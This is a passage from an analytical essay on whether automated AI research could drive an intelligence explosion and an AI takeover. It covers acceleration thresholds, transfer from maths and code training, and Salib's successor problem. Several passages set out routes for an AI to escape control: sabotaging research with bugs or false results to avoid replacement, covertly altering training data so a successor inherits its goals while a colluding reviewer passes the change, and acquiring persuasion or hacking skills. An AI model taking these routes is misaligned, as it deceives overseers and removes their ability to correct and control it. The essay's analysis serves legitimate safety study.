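If *r* were 2.1, the fourfold gain would already be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. The conclusion that AI progress has not reached the threshold therefore depends on the value of *r*, which is poorly known. The value of 1 relies on a 2024 estimate that efficiency triples every year. It also assumes that research effort triples every year, but Cunningham and colleagues can't calculate that growth properly because they don't know how companies divide their research spending. If companies now use far more AI labour, as OpenAI's 100-fold figure suggests, research effort may be growing faster than assumed, which would make *r* lower.

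Of the three terms, how much capability improves with efficiency is the best measured. But the measurement relies on the assumption that better algorithms and more compute have the same effect on capability, and the evidence that some methods help only at large scale casts doubt on this.

Cunningham and colleagues found almost no direct evidence of how research effort responds to capability, which makes this the weakest part of the calculation. They think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. The staff who reported that gain were also describing Mythos Preview, while the 16-point difference is for Opus 4.8.

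Research effort also includes compute for experiments, so a fourfold gain in what people produce raises it less than fourfold. Suppose salaries make up a third of research costs, as they did in the estimate for training models, and research effort responds to labour in proportion to that share. Making staff four times as productive would then raise research effort only about 1.6-fold (the cube root of 4). That would be about 3 per cent per ECI point, and the product would stay below 1 even with an *r* of 2.1.

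Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way to estimate *s*, based on how much companies spend on running AI researchers. It multiplies two quantities:

*s* = value of one ECI point × AI's share of research spending.

Older studies imply that one point helps research about as much as a 15 to 30 per cent rise in the number of AI researchers. Even at 30 per cent, running AI researchers would have to take up more than half of all research spending before *s* reached 0.15. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on this share, but they think it is still low compared with the shares for staff and experiments, which would put *s* well below the threshold.

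This is an average over 16 points, and the latest points may have added more than the earlier ones. If the first ten made research 1.3 times as productive and the last six raised that to four times, then by the same formula each of the last six added about 19 per cent, which is above the threshold even though the average is below it. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, and point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

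If the effect keeps growing, it could pass the threshold well before full automation, unless *r* falls at the same time. A company would therefore have to keep measuring both the effect and *r*.

### Better measurements

Cunningham and colleagues list the data they would need from AI companies. Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of research automation and its effects. Between them, they cover most of the unknowns:

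| Unknown | Possible measurement | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| How much a better model helps research | Assign more or less capable models at random and compare productivity | Skilled researchers are expensive |
| How much AI can achieve alone | Give the same problems to people, AI and mixed teams | The result depends on which problems they get |
| How fast efficiency grows | Measure the compute needed each year to reach the same scores | It may require training extra models |
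| How fast research effort grows | Publish yearly spending on staff, experiments and running AI | Companies want to keep it secret |
| What researchers still do | Record how they divide their time | Privacy |
| How well people check AI's work | Compare defects in AI's output under different levels of review | Many defects appear only later |

An experiment that assigns models at random would reduce the uncertainty most, because it would measure *s* directly. A company would have to repeat the experiment with each new model to find out whether *s* is rising. The experiment would also have to use real research projects, because a model's score on short programming tasks can rise much faster than its usefulness.

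Epoch AI suggests that surveys ask researchers how much AI helps with each task on its list of AI research work, so that a large gain in writing code would not hide a small one in choosing experiments. Companies could sort their records of AI use by the same list, which would make their figures easier to compare.

Chan and colleagues recommend that companies also compare how much AI speeds up safety research with how much it speeds up other AI research. In a sample week in July 2026, safety work used about 6 per cent of Anthropic's AI research compute, and about 12 per cent of the compute for research that AI carried out, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The true shares may be higher, because Anthropic counted work as capability research if it advanced safety and capability equally. These figures measure only the compute used, so they don't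 show which kind of research AI sped up more.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that Chan and colleagues don't specify what values of their measures would show that automation had gone too far. Cunningham and colleagues do give a threshold for acceleration, but it depends on *r*, falling from 15 per cent per ECI point when *r* is 1 to about 7 per cent when *r* is 2.1.

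Companies are unlikely to publish all of these data. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect some of them confidentially and release only industry totals. Anthropic also plans to have outside evaluators work inside the company. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that they would have access comparable to that of employees. They could check figures such as the 26 per cent against the underlying records, but the public would still have to trust them unless they could also publish what they found.

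## Turning research skill into other capabilities

Bostrom's argument works only if skill at AI research turns into other skills, and those skills produce results in the world. A company whose AI kept finding better training methods would not automatically have a superhuman negotiator or strategist.

### A capacity that amplifies itself

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* argues that Bostrom makes this step look easy by using "intelligence" in three senses. Sometimes he means the ability to do most human cognitive tasks, sometimes a single quantity like IQ, and sometimes skill at prediction and planning. A machine that could do every human task would have the other superpowers, but there may be no single quantity to increase. A single quantity could drive its own growth as his equations describe, but a machine with a lot of it might still be useless at designing AI. Skill at planning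 doesn't obviously bring skill at science or at manipulating people. A reader replied in a comment that an AI wouldn't need a single quantity, because it could improve several abilities at once.

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) had already made a version of the argument without using the word "intelligence". It uses two capacities, *G* and *H*. *G* amplifies itself, meaning systems with more of it can create systems with proportionately more of it. *H* is something people care about, such as the ability to do science, wage war or make peace. As examples, Chalmers suggests programming ability for *G* and some specific kind of reasoning for *H*.

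The two capacities need different kinds of link. For *G* to amplify itself, people must be able to create a system with more *G* than they have. From then on, if one system has 10 per cent more *G* than another, the best system it can create must have at least 10 per cent more *G* than the best system the other can create. Chalmers calls this proportional link "strict tracking". The link from *G* to *H* can be much weaker. For any level of *H*, however high, there only has to be some level of *G* that guarantees it. Chalmers calls this "loose tracking". His argument then has two premises:

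1. *G* amplifies itself, starting from present-day humans.
2. *G* loosely tracks *H* in the systems that follow.

He concludes that both *G* and *H* will rise far above human levels unless something stops the systems from using their capacities.

Suppose we could measure design skill and persuasiveness, and each generation of AI had twice the design skill of the one before. Design skill would rise more than 100-fold in seven generations. A 100-fold rise in persuasiveness would take ten generations if it required a 1,000-fold rise in design skill, and twenty if it required a millionfold rise. So even a very weak link between the two would eventually produce large gains in persuasiveness, as long as design skill kept doubling. But the weakness of the link would matter a great deal if progress stalled after fifteen generations or a rival got there first.

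Chalmers adds that *G* need not bring *H* directly, as long as it brings the ability to create systems that have *H*. In his example, better designers probably aren't happier, but they may be better at designing happy systems. Similarly, an AI researcher with no charm might build a charming model. The link between *G* and *H* also doesn't have to hold for every possible kind of AI, only for one kind that the AI can keep building.

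Chalmers sorts the ways the argument could fail into three groups. Structural obstacles would stop *G* from amplifying itself, for example if each gain produced a smaller one. Correlation obstacles would keep *H* from growing with *G*, for example if better programming brought no progress on social problems. Manifestation obstacles would stop systems from using capacities they already had. These might include a war, an energy shortage, a law against building more capable AI, or an AI unwilling to create a successor. Chalmers considers manifestation obstacles the most serious, especially unwillingness and deliberate prevention. He calls the strength of the correlations an open question but suspects that enough capacities would correlate to make the result interesting.

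### An AI researcher sets out to persuade

Suppose an AI is better than any human at AI research but poor at persuasion, and it decides to build a model that is superhuman at persuasion.

An AI researching persuasion has to begin by choosing a measure of success. It could measure how far people's opinions move on a scale from 0 to 100 immediately after a conversation, which is quick but might favour arguments that people forget within a week. Someone seeking power would care more about whether people vote differently six months later, but that takes six months to find out. A clever AI can invent good measures in seconds, but it can't be sure by thinking alone that a quick measure predicts a slow one. In the 2026 persuasion experiments, most of the AI's effect on opinions had gone when the researchers asked again months later.

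The AI then needs data on what persuades people. The web is full of speeches, debates and sales manuals, but few come with a record of whether they changed anyone's mind, and better methods can't recover results that nobody wrote down. Political campaigns and charities have better records, but the AI could get these only if the organizations agreed to share them or it stole them.

Research skill helps most with training. The AI could train one model to predict how people respond to a message, then use those predictions to score a second model, the persuader, during reinforcement learning. With enough chips, it could compare hundreds of designs this way without involving anyone. However, the persuader would learn to exploit the predictor's mistakes.

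For that reason the AI has to test the persuader on people. Suppose changes in people's opinions have a standard deviation of 20 points. By the usual statistical standards, the AI would need about 800 volunteers to detect that one version was 4 points more persuasive than another, and about 12,500 to detect a 1-point difference. If each conversation took 14 minutes, the larger test would take about 2,900 hours of the volunteers' time, though the conversations could run side by side and the test might take only a day. But thinking faster wouldn't shorten a six-month follow-up, so testing five versions one after another would take two and a half years. Better experimental design would reduce the number of volunteers, and the AI could rely mostly on quick tests and occasionally check them against slow ones.

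Deployment depends even more on other people. The persuader needs a way to reach an audience, such as customers, social media accounts or an official who asks for its advice. Companies can close its accounts, governments can require it to identify itself as an AI, and people can stop listening. If it succeeds, its audience may become more suspicious, which would make its earlier data less useful.

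The AI on an isolated computer in Bostrom's book would have the hardest version of this problem, because it would have to learn persuasion almost entirely from text. Its keepers would be its only audience, and they might switch it off after one clumsy attempt. It would still have some chance of succeeding, since the models that beat elite debaters in 2026 had no special training in persuasion. But those models had thousands of strangers to talk to and risked nothing by failing.

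Hacking would be much easier to learn than persuasion, because the AI could practise on copies of common software on its own chips and would need outside access mainly for the real attack. Strategy is probably harder to learn than persuasion, because wars and elections are rare and no two are alike. So an AI might use its research skill to learn one of these skills within weeks and still be waiting for results on another years later.

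### When only narrow capabilities accelerate

Cunningham and colleagues show how algorithms could improve faster and faster without a matching acceleration elsewhere. They divide AI capability into two parts. Narrow capabilities help to improve algorithms, and broad capabilities are useful in the wider economy. Better algorithms raise both, but only narrow capabilities feed back into AI research. The condition for algorithms to keep accelerating is therefore

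φ + (response of new improvements to narrow capability) × (response of narrow capability to efficiency) > 1.

The condition doesn't require broad capabilities, so an AI could satisfy it without ever getting better at law or diplomacy.

Broad capabilities accelerate only under a further condition. Let *p* be the percentage rise in broad capability when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 per cent. Broad capability then grows at *p* times the growth rate of efficiency. If *p* falls quickly enough as algorithms improve, broad capability slows down even while algorithms speed up. Broad capabilities accelerate if

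left side of the first condition + percentage change in *p* per 1 per cent rise in efficiency > 1.

Cunningham and colleagues call the added term a "superelasticity" because it measures how an elasticity changes. If *p* stays the same, the term is zero and broad capabilities accelerate along with the algorithms.

Suppose the left side of the first condition is 1.2, and *p* falls by 0.3 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in efficiency. The new total is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, which is below 1. After ten doublings of efficiency, algorithms would be improving four times as fast as at the start, but *p* would have fallen to an eighth of its original value, so broad capability would be growing half as fast as at the start.

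According to Cunningham and colleagues, *p* could fall if ordinary increases in scale made AI better than people at optimising algorithms, while a lack of data held it back in other practical fields. They call the clean split between narrow and broad a strong simplification. In practice, an acceleration might include everything that is easy to check, such as much of mathematics and programming, and might later spread to other work.

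Bostrom's argument requires only that broad capabilities become good enough, which could happen even if their growth slowed. An AI that wanted to be persuasive could also choose research projects that raise *p*, whereas a company that cared mainly about programming might let *p* fall. But choosing different projects wouldn't supply missing data on how people respond.

### Does training on mathematics and code improve other skills?

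Several experiments have tested whether training models on mathematics or code also improves their performance on other tasks. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared 18 publicly available models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. On average, accuracy rose by about 2.9 percentage points in the fields the models had trained on and fell by about 3.2 points in other fields.

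Many of those models had trained on a mixture of subjects, so Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of one small model on 40,000 problems each. One copy trained on mathematics, another on programming, and the third on other subjects that require a lot of knowledge. Training on mathematics improved programming and vice versa, but neither improved answers to legal, financial or medical questions. Training on the third group of subjects, which are less structured, improved both mathematics and programming.

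Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, got more encouraging results, but only with one training method. They trained two copies of a 14-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics questions, one by imitating a stronger model's worked solutions and the other by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct final answers. The average mathematics score rose from 27.7 per cent to 49.8 with imitation and to 53.8 with reinforcement learning. On tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation, the average fell from 45.7 per cent to 21.1 with imitation but rose to 53.2 with reinforcement learning.

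The two studies may disagree partly because their models started with different abilities. Huan and colleagues began with a raw model that scored only 10 per cent on the conversation test, so some of its improvement may have come from learning to answer questions properly. Hu and colleagues chose models that could already follow basic instructions.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, separated the effect of the training questions from the effect of the scoring. In each run, they trained a small model on 5,000 questions. Some runs scored only the final answer, using an automatic check. Others used a reward model, a second AI that has learned from human preferences to score whole answers. The table gives some of their results, along with those of an existing model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects.

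| Training | Mathematics | Programming | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics, automatic check | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| 46 times as many checkable questions | 77.0% | 85.4% | 30.3% |
| Half mathematics, half chat, reward model | 78.6% | 81.1% | 54.0% |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

Training on mathematics made the model much better at conversation, but adding many more questions with checkable answers brought almost no further gain. Training on chat made it twice as good at conversation and improved its mathematics and programming about as much as training on mathematics did. An AI judged the conversations, so the scores are only a proxy for human judgment. Still, the results suggest that an AI researcher can't make a model excellent at conversation just by training it on more problems with checkable answers. It needs a score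 that reflects how people react, and such scores ultimately come from people.

These were small models, and larger ones may carry over more of what they learn. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model on 1,700 programming tasks, and it improved on all six outside programming benchmarks they tried. One of these benchmarks involves building complete software systems, which takes many hours, far longer than any of the training tasks. The model completed 1 of 20 systems before this training and 5 after it.

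Mehta and colleagues compared the model's work before and after training and found that it had mostly learned how to finish a job. It kept track of every requirement, wrote tests based on the request instead of on its own code, and avoided breaking things that already worked. These habits would also help someone run an election campaign, but all six benchmarks were about programming. In an earlier study by the same group, training on office work with no programming raised a programming score from 20.5 to 26.3 per cent. The group works for Surge AI, which benefits from evidence that the training data it sells are useful.

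The evidence to date therefore supports some spill-over from mathematics and code, but less than Bostrom's argument would need if spill-over were the only way to gain other skills. An AI that had not become more tactful by learning mathematics could still read Yin and colleagues' results and train its successor on conversations. This route depends on Chalmers's weaker requirement, that a better AI researcher is better at building systems with the other skill. None of the experiments tested that requirement, because they measured only whether a model that improves at one skill also improves at another.

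### From ability to power

Even a brilliant strategist may not get its way. Bostrom argued that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans enormous power over other animals. But in a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, Ernest Davis compared the elephant with the mouse and supported his comparison by pointing out that the much larger increase before humans had no such effect.

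Davis's example shows that greater intelligence doesn't always bring more power. It is less effective against an AI that already has Bostrom's superpowers, which are strategically useful by definition. An elephant also can't sell its services and hire people with the money, as an AI or its owner could. But the example does weaken the claim that greater intelligence would give an AI those superpowers in the first place. An AI might become as far superior to humans as an elephant is to a mouse, yet gain the kind of ability that brings little influence.

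The value of extra ability also depends on the task. In noughts and crosses, a careful child can always force a draw, so a superintelligence would have no advantage. In chess, the best programs beat every human. The value of superintelligence in persuasion, strategy and other capabilities depends on how far the best humans are from the best possible performance.

In the discussion beneath *Superintelligence 8*, Katja Grace, who ran the reading group, also questioned Bostrom's history. Humans became powerful largely because they could pass on what they learned, so each generation started with more knowledge. Grace asked why we should credit general intelligence for this, when the cause might have been specific improvements in storing and communicating information. If so, better language, memory and bandwidth might matter more than a cleverer individual mind. One reader replied that better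 communication may already be reaching diminishing returns, and that AI mainly needs better algorithms.

Grace's point may be a reason to expect AI to be more powerful, not less. Copies of a model can share what they have learned far more completely than people can, and a new model is trained on much of what humanity has written. Chalmers, in a reply to his critics also titled *The Singularity*, gave a similar answer to the objection that intelligence depends on culture. He said developers could surround an AI with other intelligent systems, although this might take more resources than building a single mind. An AI can't simply copy the part of human culture that exists as factories, laws, armies and habits of trust, and a secretive AI would have little access to it.

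In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people confuse intelligence with power, the ability to change one's environment. They think modern humans have much the same brains as their ancestors but are more powerful because of technology. They therefore argue that an advanced AI should be compared with a team of people who have good tools, including AI tools. They doubt that many real tasks are like chess, where human limitations are so severe that AI can far outperform people. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

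The 2026 persuasion experiments only partly test that prediction. AI raised more money than professional fundraisers, but giving away a few pence is a very small sacrifice. Its advantage over debaters came largely from writing faster and at greater length, which fits the idea that people are already close to the limit in some respects. However, deployed AIs aren't slowed to human writing speed, so they would keep the advantage of speed.

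Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is much more optimistic about what AI can achieve, yet his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) lists similar limits. Cells, animals and people react at their own speed. Some questions can't be answered without data that don't exist yet. Some systems are so chaotic that even a superintelligence could predict them only slightly further ahead than we can. Laws, habits and physics also limit what anyone can do.

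All of these appear in the persuasion example, where the AI has to wait for its six-month follow-up, find records of people changing their minds, cope with unpredictable events during the campaign, and obey or evade the election rules. Amodei argues that most of these limits weaken over time because an intelligent system finds ways around them. It might design an experiment that needs a tenth of the subjects, or find a country with looser rules. He expected AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. That is an enormous change, but it is only about a tenfold acceleration, even though he imagined a workforce of millions of copies thinking at least ten times as fast as people.

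Limits of this kind slow the conversion of skill into power more than they prevent it. They do little to weaken a claim about indirect reach, because that claim involves no deadline. They matter much more for an AI that has to act before its rivals catch up or its owners notice.

### Other routes to the same powers

In Chalmers's argument, *G* doesn't have to be skill at AI research. It could be any ability that leads to more of itself and to other abilities. One comment in the reading group's discussion described an AI that could only trade shares. If it were much better than its competitors, it could spend its profits on hiring people whose work would produce the intelligence explosion. An AI skilled at social manipulation could recruit researchers or persuade a government to fund them. A hacking AI could steal computing time, finished models and unpublished methods.

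If these skills were superpowers in Bostrom's strict sense, each would probably be enough to gain the others. An AI that was more productive than the rest of the economy combined could outspend every other AI project. An AI that could hack better than everyone else combined could copy each rival's discoveries as soon as they appeared. Bostrom was therefore right to reject the claim that only intelligence amplification can lead to the other superpowers.

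With skills that are merely superhuman, the other routes look weaker. A trading AI that earned $50 billion could buy about as much compute as OpenAI committed to buying for 2026, which would make it one competitor among several. A thief could match the best existing model but couldn't surpass it without new research. These routes also give other people more chances to interfere. Another reader in the same discussion thought the world would close its stock markets before it let one trader dominate them. Recruits can resign or talk to journalists, and they work only at human speed.

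Most of these skills also cannot directly improve themselves. In his reply, Chalmers recounts a teacher's parody of Good's argument, in which a superteacher trains even better teachers, who train better ones still, leading to a "teaching explosion". Chalmers doubted that this would happen, because a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better, and because every pupil's human brain has limits. Money does grow when its owner reinvests it, but even at 30 per cent a year it takes more than two and a half years to double.

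AI research differs from the other skills because its product can be a better AI researcher, one not limited by the size of a human brain. An AI with this skill would need fewer helpers and might improve much faster than one that had to buy or steal its improvements. That gives intelligence amplification an advantage over the other skills, but an AI can also gain new mental abilities from AI research done by others. A company that stopped its AI from working on AI design would therefore still have to watch for attempts to persuade or pay others to do it. The AI would be taking a risk too, because those people might keep the improved system for themselves.

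## Whether the AI, its successors or its owners would hold the gains

The phrase "an AI improves its own cognition" can describe any of three processes. In self-modification, a system changes its own code or the adjustable numbers inside its network. In succession, a system designs and trains a separate model, which can exist alongside it. In organisational improvement, a company uses its staff, many AI systems and ordinary software to build its next model.

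An AI system that modifies itself keeps the gains, provided the changes don't alter its goals. If it trains a successor instead, the successor holds them. A company keeps the gains for as long as it can direct the models it builds.

AI development in 2026 is mostly organisational improvement. Using a finished model doesn't normally change its network. The company trains the next model separately, with code and data that the older one helped to produce. At Anthropic and OpenAI, people still direct or supervise the research that AI does. If the companies let AI decide what to train and how, organisational improvement would become succession without any new technology.

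The process can extend beyond one company. Burtsev treats self-improvement as a property of a whole research system, including its people and chips, and lets gains spread between organisations through publications, shared software and staff who change jobs. Suppose a gain of 1 at either of two companies leads to a gain of 0.7 at the same company in the next cycle and 0.4 at the other. A company working alone would see its gains fade from 1 to 0.7 and then 0.49. But if both companies start with a gain of 1 and gains spread between them, each gains 1.1 in the next cycle and 1.21 in the one after. Progress then amplifies itself in a way neither company could sustain alone, and no single AI holds the gains.

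### Drexler's case against the self-improving agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that fast, AI-driven progress doesn't require an AI that improves itself. AI research consists of many loosely connected tasks, such as inventing training methods, comparing architectures and writing benchmarks, and none of them needs a system that can do everything. Developers can automate them one at a time with specialised tools. Each tool speeds up work on the others, until AI does nearly all the research and the technology as a whole improves itself without any single system doing so.

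Drexler called the result "comprehensive AI services". Each service performs a limited task for a client, and one of them develops new services. A translation service, for example, might contain more knowledge about the world than any person has and still only translate text. Its developers could improve it by collecting data from all its users and releasing a new version, so the translator itself would never need the ability to build AI.

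Drexler's argument bears on Bostrom's takeover scenario, in which an AI becomes superhuman at AI research before it does at strategy or persuasion. Drexler pointed out that developers would then have a powerful research tool before they had a dangerous agent, and could use the tool to speed up their ordinary work. Sealing the research process inside one agent would not make the research simpler, and it would hide the work from the people who wanted the results. He also expected efficiency to keep the tools focused, because a well-optimised component would have no spare time to plan a takeover.

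The usual reply is that developers have strong reasons to build capable agents. Some customers want an outcome, such as a profitable business, and would rather give one agent a broad goal than choose and combine dozens of services. AI companies have the same incentive in their own research. Anthropic's agents spend most of their session time waiting for a person, so an agent that needs fewer instructions is worth a lot. A general system may also be easier to build than many specialised ones, as large language models have turned out to be.

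Drexler agreed that people would probably build general, self-directed agents unless someone actively prevented it, because so many want to. He also saw no sharp line between safe services and unsafe agents. But he expected self-directed agents to add little practical value, and to arrive in a world that already had very capable services, which people could use to design and test defences in advance.

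The way AI companies work in 2026 supports Drexler's account of how AI research is organised, but not his account of its components. Research is spread over many separate sessions, with tests and reviews between them, and finished models are products of the process. However, the same general model may write code, review it, propose experiments and answer customers' questions. These models also work as agents, pursuing a goal for hours at a time. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test, which shows that an agent can stay focused on a limited task and still pursue it in ways nobody wanted.

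### The successor problem

Once a general agent does the research, it matters whether the agent has goals of its own. Chalmers considered an AI's unwillingness to create a successor one of the most serious obstacles to an intelligence explosion. People fear that an AI more capable than they are, with different goals, would compete with them for resources and win. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib argued that an AI might be unwilling to build a more capable successor for the same reason.

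Salib's example is an AI that makes paper clips and aims to build a better paper-clip maker. It could train the successor with the same scoring rule that its developers used to train it. But if the rule rewards each AI only for the clips it makes itself, the successor scores highest by taking the metal its creator uses.

The two AIs could instead share one score, so that a clip made by either counts for both. That still might not work, because an AI doesn't necessarily value what its scoring rule measures. The original AI earned its rewards by bending metal into clips, so it may have come to value bending metal. Its successor may discover that casting clips from molten metal is faster, and come to value casting. The successor would then raise the shared score while using up metal that the original AI would rather bend.

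Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation and have observed it in simple systems. In one experiment that Salib describes, an AI learned to open chests with keys in a setting that always had more chests than keys. When the researchers moved it to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys, including those it couldn't use.

To avoid the problem, the AI would have to copy its actual goals into its successor, but in a neural network these goals are spread over billions of numbers that nobody yet knows how to read. Self-modification has the same difficulty. Salib argues that an AI could not rely on a plan to undo any change that altered its goals, because the altered AI would want to keep its new ones.

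Salib's conclusion depends on when an AI gains three abilities: improving AI, recognizing the risk of doing so, and aligning a more capable system (giving it the goals its creator wants).

| Order in which the abilities appear | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Improve, see the risk, align | Improves itself for a while, then pauses until it can align a successor |
| Improve, align, see the risk | Improves itself without pausing |
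| See the risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align a successor |
| See the risk, align, improve | Waits until it is able to improve itself, then does so |
| Align before either of the others | Improves itself as soon as it can |

He considers the third order by far the most likely. To improve AI deliberately, a system has to understand that it has goals and that a better system might pursue goals in unexpected ways. That understanding is almost enough to see the risk, but improving AI also requires advanced knowledge of machine learning, which makes it harder. Aligning a more capable AI is harder still, because there seem to be many more ways to build one with the wrong goals than with the right ones. Human experience fits this order, since most people can understand the danger from a film, few can advance AI, and nobody has solved alignment.

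Salib therefore predicted that progress would level off at roughly human ability, at least if the AIs could decide. If alignment is easier than he thinks, AIs might never pause, but people would probably have solved it too.

### Why an AI might build a successor anyway

Salib's argument applies only to an AI that has lasting goals, sees the threat to them, can't pass them on and is able to refuse. He excludes tools that have no model of their own goals, so the argument doesn't cover most of Drexler's services, and it may not cover current agents either. When Salib first posted the paper in May 2023, AI did little AI research. Three years later, AI systems were helping to build their successors on a large scale, and METR found that Anthropic's progress had sped up. This counts against expecting a plateau soon. It is weaker evidence about what an AI would do if it could choose freely, because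 today's agents follow instructions and a company can replace one that refuses.

*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, disagrees with Salib, arguing that AIs will probably improve themselves once they can, because being smarter helps with almost any goal. It also suggests that an AI might solve the successor problem by designing a more comprehensible AI that can understand itself.

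An AI could start with less risky improvements, such as rewriting the code that runs its network to produce the same outputs faster, or using the saved computing power to run more copies of itself. Salib objects that the copies might become rivals. If the original wants to be the one that bends as much metal as possible, for example, each copy would want that for itself. He also thinks that an AI running much faster might develop new priorities, and that acquiring better hardware would take many visible steps.

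The objection about copies depends on the AI having a selfish goal of this kind. Anthropic's team of Claude agents shared their findings while working on a research project together, although they were following instructions. Faster code and more copies could therefore make an AI somewhat more capable without a successor. However, an AI that lacked a skill such as persuasion would usually need to train a new model to acquire it, and the successor problem would return.

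Claude agents have already worked on how to supervise a stronger model with a weaker one, which is what an AI would have to do to control a more capable successor. If AI solves that problem, Salib expects it to go ahead and build the successor, and perhaps even to accept its own replacement gladly.

An AI might also build a successor without solving the problem, if it had enough to gain. Let *u* be how much of its goal it expects to achieve alone, *V* how much an aligned successor would achieve, and *p* the probability that the successor is aligned. If a misaligned successor would achieve none of the goal, building one is worthwhile when

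*p* × *V* > *u*, or *p* > *u* / *V*.

If the AI could achieve 10 units alone and an aligned successor could achieve 1,000, building the successor would be worthwhile if it had more than a 1 per cent chance of being aligned. An AI that already controlled vast resources and could achieve 900 units alone would have more to lose, so it would want a chance above 90 per cent. The successor problem should therefore restrain a powerful AI more than a weak one.

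Expecting to be replaced has a similar effect. Companies tend to stop running old models once they have better ones, which brings *u* close to zero. Salib sees this as another reason for AIs to obstruct human research, for example by adding bugs or producing false results. But an AI that couldn't stop its replacement might prefer to help build it, because it could then influence the replacement's goals.

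Other AIs may care little whether their successor shares their goals. A model that mainly wants to complete its assigned tasks would train a successor if told to. Even if most AIs refused, the few that didn't mind would build the next generation. Salib thinks AIs might prevent this by cooperating, since only a few would be able to improve AI at first, and identical copies could predict one another's choices. The cooperating AIs would also have to stop people from training a more willing one.

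People face the successor problem too, since they are building systems that may become more capable than they are. If they learn to align these systems before an unaligned AI does, they can keep the gains through each new generation. If the AI learns first, it can build successors that serve its own goals, provided it can get the chips.

### Chips, money and permission

An AI with excellent research ideas still needs somebody to run its experiments and train its successor. A company decides how to use its chips, which models to train and who may use them, and it can stop the work, as OpenAI did in 2026. An AI has no legal right to own chips or hold money, so it would have to act through a person or a company, or steal what it needs. It might run a small experiment unnoticed, but a full-sized training run would be hard to hide.

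The same research skill can therefore make an AI's owner powerful while leaving the AI with nothing. Who that owner is depends on what progress requires. Davidson and colleagues expect an intelligence explosion driven by software alone to benefit whoever owns the existing chips and the best algorithms, most likely in the United States. If the leader pulled far enough ahead, power could end up with one country or even one company. They warn that the people running such an AI project might use AI to stage a coup.

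If progress also required better chips, the companies that design and make them would gain influence, along with the governments of Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. If it required a huge expansion of industry, countries that can build quickly, such as China and the Gulf states, would be more involved. So the more hardware an intelligence explosion needs, the more people whoever leads it has to pay or persuade, and the more widely the gains are likely to spread.

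Drexler also thought that secret, rapidly improving tools could open wide gaps between competitors and concentrate capabilities in the leader. His model has no self-improving agent, but somebody could still dominate everyone else. He expected senior decision-makers to keep control of strategy because they would have time to compare the options that AI proposed, which would protect their power but not necessarily anyone else's.

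A state can take the gains from a company by requiring a licence for large training runs, restricting the sale of chips, becoming the company's most important customer or taking over the project. A company that wanted to resist would need its AI to make it powerful before the government acted. Inside a company or a state, a small group could benefit most. Leaders usually depend on large numbers of staff, who can refuse orders. An AI workforce that obeyed every instruction would remove much of that dependence.

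An owner's control over an AI depends on its ability to check what the AI does. If an AI writes most of the code for training the next model, it might alter the data or the scoring so that the successor shares its goals. The company would pay for the chips and approve the training run without knowing whose goals the new model had. The AI would first have to work out how to pass on its goals, and do so without being noticed. But Anthropic already relies partly on Claude to review Claude's code, and a reviewer that shared the goals of the AI that wrote the code might let such a change through.

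## How long the process takes compared with rivals' progress

If an AI company automates its research before its rivals do, how much it can gain before they catch up depends on how long its lead is and how much faster it moves than they do.

### What a four-month lead is worth

Suppose a company is four months ahead of its closest rival when AI takes over its research. The rival needs four months to reach the same point. In that time, the leader makes four months of progress at the normal pace, 12 months at three times that pace, or 40 months at ten times.

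These figures assume that the rival hasn't sped up yet. Let *d* be the lead in months at the normal pace, and let *s* and *f* be the speeds of the leader and the follower as multiples of that pace. The follower reaches the leader's starting point after *d* / *f* months. By then the leader is ahead by

*d* × *s* / *f*

months of normal progress. For a four-month lead, this gives:

| Leader's speed | Follower's speed | Time until the follower reaches the leader's starting point | Gap at that moment, in months of normal progress |
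|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 months | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 months | 12 |
| 10 | 1 | 4 months | 40 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 months | 20 |
| 10 | 10 | 12 days | 4 |

If the follower then automates its own research and moves as fast as the leader, the gap stops growing. A follower 40 months of normal progress behind can cover that distance in four months at ten times the normal pace. In the last row, both companies speed up equally, for example because both can buy the same AI tools. The leader's technical advantage is then no larger than before, and it lasts only 12 days.

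With a lead of only four months, the size of the initial speed-up can matter more than whether progress sustains its own acceleration. If software takes 100 days to double at first, the leader completes roughly 1.2 doublings in that time whether the return to research, *r*, is 0.7 or 1.2. If the first doubling takes only ten days, *r* matters a great deal. The leader completes about five and a half doublings if *r* is 0.7, but if it is 1.2 the formula reaches infinity after 92 days, so the leader would reach the limits of its hardware before the follower had automated anything.

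The leader also has to turn its research skill into other capabilities, and the follower keeps making progress in the meantime. Suppose the leader wants an AI that can change people's minds lastingly, and needs one month of research followed by a six-month test on volunteers. The leader finishes after seven months, while the follower automates its research in month four and could finish the same work in month eleven. The leader is only four months ahead in persuasion, even if it is 40 months of normal progress ahead in AI research. Faster research multiplies a lead only in skills that an AI can develop without waiting for results from the outside world.

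### Whether one project would pull away

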